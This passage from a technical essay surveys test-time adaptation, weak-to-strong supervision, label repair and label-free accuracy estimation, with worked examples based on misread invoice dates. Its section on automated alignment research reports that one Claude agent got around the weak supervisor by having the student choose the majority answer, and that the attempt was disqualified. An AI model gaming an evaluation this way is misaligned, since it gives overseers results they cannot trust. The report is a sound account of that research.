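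Suppose the company has 1,100 invoices, a clerk labels 100 of them at random, and the model has to learn how often the day comes first. According to the pseudo-labels, the share is 10%, both overall and among the 100, but the clerk finds that it is 60% among the 100. Pooling the 100 true labels with the other 1,000 pseudo-labels gives (60 + 100)/1,100, or about 15%. The doubly robust loss is lowest at 10% − 10% + 60% = 60%, which is the overall pseudo-label share, minus the pseudo-label share among the 100, plus the clerk's share.

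The method can remove a systematic error, but only if the labelled inputs are representative. If the clerk labels only American invoices, the true labels and pseudo-labels agree on them, so the correction is zero and the Spanish dates stay wrong. The correction is also uncertain when there are few labels. In the example, the estimate of 60% would typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

### Right-or-wrong feedback

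People can often judge whether an answer is right more quickly than they can supply the correct one. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025), Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues adapt an image classifier while a person marks a few of its predictions as right or wrong. Their method, BiTTA, selects images on which the model is uncertain for the person to check, and uses the feedback as a reward. Where the model is confident, BiTTA rewards predictions that stay the same when it randomly switches off parts of the network. Lee and colleagues report accuracy 13.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier methods.

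The value of this feedback depends on the number of possible answers. If a classifier chooses only between day-first and month-first, "wrong" identifies the correct answer, but with 1,000 classes it rules out just one. BiTTA would also be unlikely to select the Spanish dates for feedback, because the model is confident about them, and its agreement reward could strengthen the mistake. Finding such errors requires feedback on some confident answers, for example through random audits.

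### Tool checks in place of labels

For some tasks, a program can check an answer that nobody has labelled. Liao and colleagues added such checks to TTRL. A language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as five votes instead of one.

Suppose six of ten solutions give 12 and four give 15, the correct answer. Each solution counts as one vote, or five if it passes the check. If one of the 12s and two of the 15s pass, 12 gets 10 votes and 15 gets 12. The correct answer wins even though the checker approved a wrong solution and failed to approve two correct ones.

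This tolerance matters because the checker was right only about 73% of the time. Giving the approved solutions extra votes worked better than counting only those solutions, and training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary TTRL. Accuracy improved in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but often by no more than the usual variation between runs. On MATH-500, for example, the same model went from 73.0% to 74.6%, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points.

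The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. A solver can test whether a proposed answer fits all the characters' statements. Ordinary TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

Running code helps with calculation mistakes because the interpreter does the arithmetic independently of the model. It doesn't help if the checking model shares a misunderstanding and writes it into the program. A calendar function wouldn't catch the misread 03/04/2026 either, because both readings are valid dates.

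How a model uses the tool also matters. Liao and colleagues also let the model run code while it solved the problems, then took a majority vote on the results. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary TTRL, probably because mistakes in using the tool added to mistakes in reasoning.

### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Labels can have systematic errors of their own, especially if the task is too hard for whoever supplies them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with models that are now several generations old. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, and measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

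PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on true labels. The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%.

A student that fits the weak labels too closely copies the supervisor's mistakes. To reduce this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues added a confidence loss that partly trains the student on its own answers:

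(1 − α) × loss against the weak label + α × loss against the student's current answer.

Suppose the student prefers one of two answers, giving it probability p, but the weak label is the other answer. The combined loss is lowest at p = α, so with α = 0.75, training moves p towards 0.75 and the student keeps its answer. Without the confidence loss, training would move p towards 0. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

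The loss works when the student's answers are better than the supervisor's, but when they are worse, it preserves the student's mistakes. For example, if a student reads the Spanish date month-first with probability 0.96, a correct weak label would lower that probability only to 0.75.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, proved in a simplified setting that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels can't both fully remove a strong model's unwanted style and avoid copying the labels' errors. In this setting, the model can answer in two ways, such as in an ordinary style or like a pirate, and the weak labels show the desired style but contain random errors. If the model stays close to its original behaviour, it keeps some of the unwanted style, and if it follows the labels closely, it copies their errors.

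One remedy is to put several examples labelled by the weak model in the strong model's prompt, have the strong model answer each training question again, and train it on the new answers. In one example, the weak model answered in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. With other pirate-style answers in its prompt, the strong model, GPT-3.5, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman.

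This works because the examples share a style but not their factual errors. If every weak label came from reading Spanish dates month-first, the strong model could easily mistake that reading for part of the task. Somerstep and colleagues assume random errors, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a follow-up with much higher scores. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters. Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

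The best method transferred well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to programming, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method worsened performance on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The search for these methods also used true labels. After each attempt, a server gave the Claude agents a PGR score, which requires true labels to calculate. The student never trained on these labels, but they guided the choice of method. A developer whose only labels came from the weak supervisor could not repeat this search.

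One agent also bypassed the supervisor. It found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the attempt.

### Repairing the training labels

Developers can also correct wrong labels before or during training. In *DE-Venus*, Yang and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 90% of the answers to a set of training problems. Their repair method replaces a label if the model's majority answer has stayed the same for several rounds and that answer makes up a growing share of the samples.

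The method worked better when the wrong labels were unlike the model's own mistakes. With half of the labels corrupted, it raised average accuracy on mathematics by 8.8 points when the wrong labels were answers the model would hardly ever give, and by 6.4 points when they were wrong answers the model had given itself. When 90% of the labels were the model's own wrong answers, the method recovered little of the lost accuracy. A rule that replaces labels with stable majority answers could also change the clerk's correct 3 April to 4 March.

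*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models for the repair. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Three well-known systems from 2020 and 2021 were trained for this on SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words that people had labelled with their meanings. GPT-5.5 relabelled the whole collection for $866, and 21% of its labels differed from the originals. Philippov and colleagues then retrained the three systems on the new labels, changing nothing else.

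| System | Original test labels: before | After | Corrected test labels: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

People supplied both sets of test labels, and the relabelling used neither, so the gains reflect more than the retrained systems' agreement with GPT-5.5. Relabelling with an open model, Gemma 4 31B, cost $155 and gave broadly similar results.

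The original training labels seem to have been systematically biased towards the first meaning listed in the dictionary. The relabelling reduced that meaning's share from 73.7% to 68.1%. The retrained systems' accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on test words whose correct meaning was not the first one listed, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest.

Better training labels helped about as much as a better model. Training BEM on the new labels raised its score on the original test labels by 3.4 points. On the same test labels, a modern system of the same type scored 3.2 points above the original BEM when trained on the old labels and 6.0 points above it when trained on the new ones.

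The gains in the table are smaller on the original test labels, probably because those labels share some of the training data's mistakes. In an extreme case, correcting only the training labels could make a model look worse. If a clerk had entered delivery dates as invoice dates in both the training and the test data, a retrained model that returned the correct dates would score lower on the test.

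## Estimating the errors that remain

After adapting its model, the company needs to know how often the model is still wrong on deployment data. It can't measure this on its labelled American invoices, just as accuracy at the source hospitals did not show the drop on the new hospital's tissue slides. Several methods estimate deployment accuracy without deployment labels, and their estimates are often close. But they miss mistakes that the model makes confidently and that other models share, so the company also needs to label a random sample of deployment data.

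### Counting confident answers

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the share of answers above a confidence threshold. Suppose the model reads 950 of 1,000 labelled American dates correctly. The company sets the threshold so that 50 of these answers fall below it, for example at 0.80. If 120 of 1,000 deployment answers then fall below 0.80, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

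Some of the 50 answers below the threshold are correct, but the same number of mistakes lie above it, so the two groups cancel out. The estimate stays accurate in deployment if the two numbers remain equal. Spanish dates misread with a confidence of 0.96 upset this balance, because the method counts them all as correct.

When a model relies on a spurious feature, its confident errors and its unconfident correct predictions can cancel out in the estimate. Suppose a bird's shape adds between 1 and 11 points to the score of the correct class, with all values equally likely, and the background adds or subtracts 5. Birds on their usual background always score at least 6. On the unusual background, the 40% of birds with a shape score below 5 are misclassified. The share with a total within 2 points of zero is also 40%, because these birds have shape scores between 3 and 7. With the threshold at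 2 points, the estimate is therefore right however many birds are on the unusual background. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simple model of this kind, but found that it fails if the genuine feature changes. If shape now adds only 1 to 6 points, 80% of the birds on the unusual background are misclassified but only 60% fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is too high.

On most benchmarks, the method's estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. With a small language model, they were off by about 1.6 points on product reviews and 7 on toxic comments. The estimates were much worse when the deployment images showed new kinds of object within a known class, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. Even the better version of the method was off by 7 to 18 points in these cases.

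Garg and colleagues also proved that no method works for every kind of shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be calculated only if the source data, the deployment inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each label is for each input. The two-worlds argument applies here too, because the model's confidence is the same whether its reading of 03/04/2026 is right or wrong. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

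### Agreement between models

Separately trained models provide another estimate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared the predictions of 50 or more neural networks on each of several shifts. Their method works as follows:

1. For many pairs of networks, measure how often the two agree on source inputs and how often they agree on deployment inputs.
2. Convert these rates to the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.
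3. Fit a straight line that predicts deployment agreement from source agreement.
4. Use the same line to predict a network's deployment accuracy from its accuracy on labelled source data.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with 95% accuracy on source data has a probit value of 1.64. The line turns this into 0.8 × 1.64 − 0.3 = 1.01, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%.

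The method relies on an observed regularity that nobody has fully explained. When the agreement rates lie close to a line, the accuracies usually lie close to nearly the same line. This holds for neural networks but not for other types of model, such as random forests. The next table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, as measured by Baek and colleagues. The last column uses a refined version of the method that also accounts for how often each network agrees with the others.

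| Deployment data | Average confidence | Agreement rate taken as accuracy | Confidence threshold | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 2.9 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 13.3 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Animals at new camera sites | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

In the last two rows, the agreement rates did not lie close to a line. A user can see this without labels and treat the estimate with caution, which is an advantage over the confidence threshold. The method also doesn't require dozens of separate networks. With versions of one network saved during training, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a new version of the ImageNet test set.

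Networks can pass the check and still share errors. If every network reads Spanish dates month-first, the networks may agree as often on Spanish invoices as on American ones. The points then lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, so the estimated accuracy on Spanish invoices equals the accuracy on American ones. Steinhardt and Liang's estimate from independent views avoids this problem only by assuming there are no shared errors of this kind.

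*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses several check models to look for the deployed model's individual mistakes. The method counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the check models' majority answer. It then trains the check models further, using the majority answers as pseudo-labels for the suspected mistakes, and repeats the process. The estimated accuracy is the share of the deployed model's answers that match the majority in the last round.

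This can expose a mistake even if every check model is wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. If they make the same mistake as the model, the accuracy estimate is too high. Across 59 pairs of source and deployment data, the better of two versions was off by an average of 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the group of datasets, compared with 5 to 40 for average confidence. However, the better version was not always the same. Check models that differed only in their random starting parameters gave the best estimates on animal photographs but were off by about 16 points on handwritten and printed digits with one type of network. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best version takes some knowledge of the data.

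### Estimates for adapted models

Adaptation can make accuracy easier to estimate. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested the agreement method on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The error in its accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 points for unadapted models to 2.3 after adaptation with Tent. On the tissue slides, the agreement rates also moved much closer to a line.

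A linear classifier shows why this might happen. If each class follows a bell curve, the classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from the class centre to the boundary, divided by the spread of the class. If a shift multiplies all distances by 0.75 and leaves the spread unchanged, every classifier's probit value is also multiplied by 0.75, so their accuracies lie on a line. Kim and colleagues found that Tent brings real networks closer to this case. The cosine between the directions of the class centres in clean and noisy images rose from 0.69 to 0.99, so most of the remaining difference was in scale.

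The linear relationship often held whether adaptation had raised or lowered accuracy, so the estimate can be used to detect some harmful adaptations. It can also help choose settings such as the learning rate. On CIFAR-10-C, choosing settings this way gave models with accuracy within one percentage point of the best available, though other rules for choosing settings without labels have been unreliable.

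Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use the adaptation itself as a test. They record a model's predictions for 1,000 images, adapt the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps and count how many predictions have changed. A changed prediction counts for more if the model was confident in it at first. If w is the weighted count, the estimated accuracy in percent is

0.00036w² − 0.32w + 75.66.

If 200 predictions change and their average weight is 0.5, their total weight w is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. Across 23 image datasets, the method's estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with about 8.2 for the best earlier method. Fitting the curve required labelled images, including corrupted ones. An unchanged prediction counts as evidence of high accuracy, so wrong answers that adaptation leaves unchanged make the estimate too high.

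A company that adapts its model continuously may want an alarm more than a single estimate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, warn that adaptation often fails silently. They calculate a lower limit on the error rate from the model's uncertainty. In simplified form, it is

share of deployment answers that are uncertain − share of source answers that are uncertain but correct.

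If these shares are 25% and 5%, at least 20% of the deployment answers are wrong. This assumes that, in deployment, the share of uncertain but correct answers has not grown by more than the share of confident mistakes. The alarm goes off when this lower limit, after allowing for chance, exceeds the source error rate by a chosen margin. If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset level.

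This lower limit remains valid when the model makes confident mistakes, but those mistakes do not raise it. If the model begins to misread a tenth of the invoices with high confidence, the alarm does not go off. The Model Collapse Step cannot be used instead, because calculating it requires the true answers.

### Random audits

To find confident mistakes, the company can have a clerk check a random sample of the model's answers. If a mistake affects 5% of inputs, the probability that a random sample of n answers contains no case of it is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 answers this is 4.8%, so the clerk has a just over 95% chance of finding at least one case.

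The result depends on random selection. Suppose the model misreads 500 of 10,000 dates with high confidence and has low confidence on 1,000 others. If the clerk checks only the low-confidence dates, he will find none of the 500 errors, even after labelling all 1,000. Choosing low-confidence inputs can make sense when the labels are for training, but it is a poor way to look for unknown mistakes.

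If the clerk checks 59 random answers and finds no mistakes, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 answers without a mistake. One case may be too little to reveal a pattern. To have a 95% chance of finding at least two cases of a mistake that affects 5% of inputs, the clerk needs to check 93 answers.

An audit's results apply only to the model it tested and the inputs it sampled, so the company has to repeat it as the model adapts and new suppliers arrive. To decide whether an adapted model is better than the original, the company needs to label only a sample of the inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose adaptation changes 400 of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 changed answers, the clerk finds that 70 went from wrong to right, 20 went from right to wrong and 10 were wrong both times. The net gain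 is 50 in 100, which suggests about 200 more correct answers among the 10,000, or 2 percentage points. A random sample of 100 from all the inputs would contain only about four changed answers. But the comparison misses inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, so the company still needs the ordinary audit.

### Prediction-powered inference

A small audit gives an imprecise error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, make it more precise by adding a model's predictions for many unlabelled inputs. Their corrected estimate of an average is

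average prediction on the unlabelled inputs − average of (prediction − true value) on the labelled inputs.

This is the same correction as in doubly robust self-training, applied to an average instead of a training loss.

Suppose a second model, called a judge, checks 10,000 answers from an adapted model and marks 70% of them as correct. A person then checks 200 other randomly chosen answers and finds 120 correct, while the judge marks 140 as correct. On these 200, the judge overstates accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 10% = 60%.

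The 200 labels alone also give 60%, but with more uncertainty. Their standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 3.5 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how the judge's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the judge approved 24 wrong answers and rejected 4 correct ones. The difference between its verdict and the truth is +1 for 24 answers, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 28/200 − 0.1² = 0.13. The verdicts on the 10,000 answers have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is then

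√(0.13/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 2.6 points.

The 95% interval narrows from 60% ± 6.8 points to 60% ± 5.1, as if the person had checked about 360 answers instead of 200. Having the judge check a million more answers would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If the judge had approved 54 wrong answers and rejected 34 correct ones, it would still overstate the rate by 10 points, but the standard error would be 4.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions. The weight falls almost to zero for the poor judge. For the better judge, the best weight is about 0.75, which lowers the standard error slightly further, to 2.5 points.

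The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution and that the model was not trained on either set. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version for cases where the same few labels have to both train the model and correct the average of its predictions. It gives more precise results than setting some labels aside for training.

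### How many labels a judge can save

Using a judge without any correction can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a company uses its old model's answers to score two improved models on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The old model is right on 80 questions. The first improved model is right on those 80 and 5 more, and the second is right on those 80 and 15 more. The first agrees with the old model on 95 questions, because it repeats 15 of the old model's mistakes, while the second agrees on only 85, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always occurs when there are only two possible answers and the improved models get right everything the judge gets right.

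A random sample of true labels can remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can then save. The limit applies under these conditions:

- Each answer is scored as right or wrong, by both the judge and the true labels.
- The labelled answers are a uniform random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average whatever mistakes the judge makes.
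- The judge's verdict matches the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Under these conditions, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). The last of these conditions implies that ρ² is at most 1/2.

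High agreement does not guarantee a saving close to this limit. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge approves 810 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The judge is right 87% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.18, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most about 243 labels without them.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain somewhat, to slightly more than two for a model only 5% less accurate than its judge.

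The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as with the Countdown puzzles. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain rises to a factor of four. Knowing about the judge's mistakes can also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate the rates at which a judge approves correct and wrong answers, and allows these rates to differ between kinds of output.

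### Correcting individual answers

Correcting an average does not correct the individual answers. In the example with the 70% approval rate, the audit suggests that the judge approved about 1,200 wrong answers among the 10,000 and rejected about 200 correct ones, but it does not identify which answers these are.

A method can estimate average accuracy well and still be poor at finding individual mistakes. On product reviews, the best self-training ensemble of Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated accuracy to within about 2 points, but its F1 score for finding the wrong answers was about 0.43. Correct answers flagged as wrong offset missed mistakes in the average, but both kinds of error remain when the flags are used to choose which answers to correct.

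The overall error rate can also be low when the rate in a small group is high. If 5% of invoices are Spanish, a random audit of 200 invoices will contain about ten Spanish ones. If five of those ten are wrong, the estimated error rate for Spanish invoices is 50%, with a standard error of 16 points. The company can label more Spanish invoices to get a better estimate, but only if it already suspects a problem with them.

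The audited mistakes can prompt that suspicion. If the clerk notices that the wrong dates all come from Spanish suppliers, the company can propose a rule to read those suppliers' dates day-first and correct thousands of answers at once. Before applying the rule, the company should test it on newly labelled Spanish invoices, because it will fit the cases that suggested it even if it is wrong for other Spanish suppliers.
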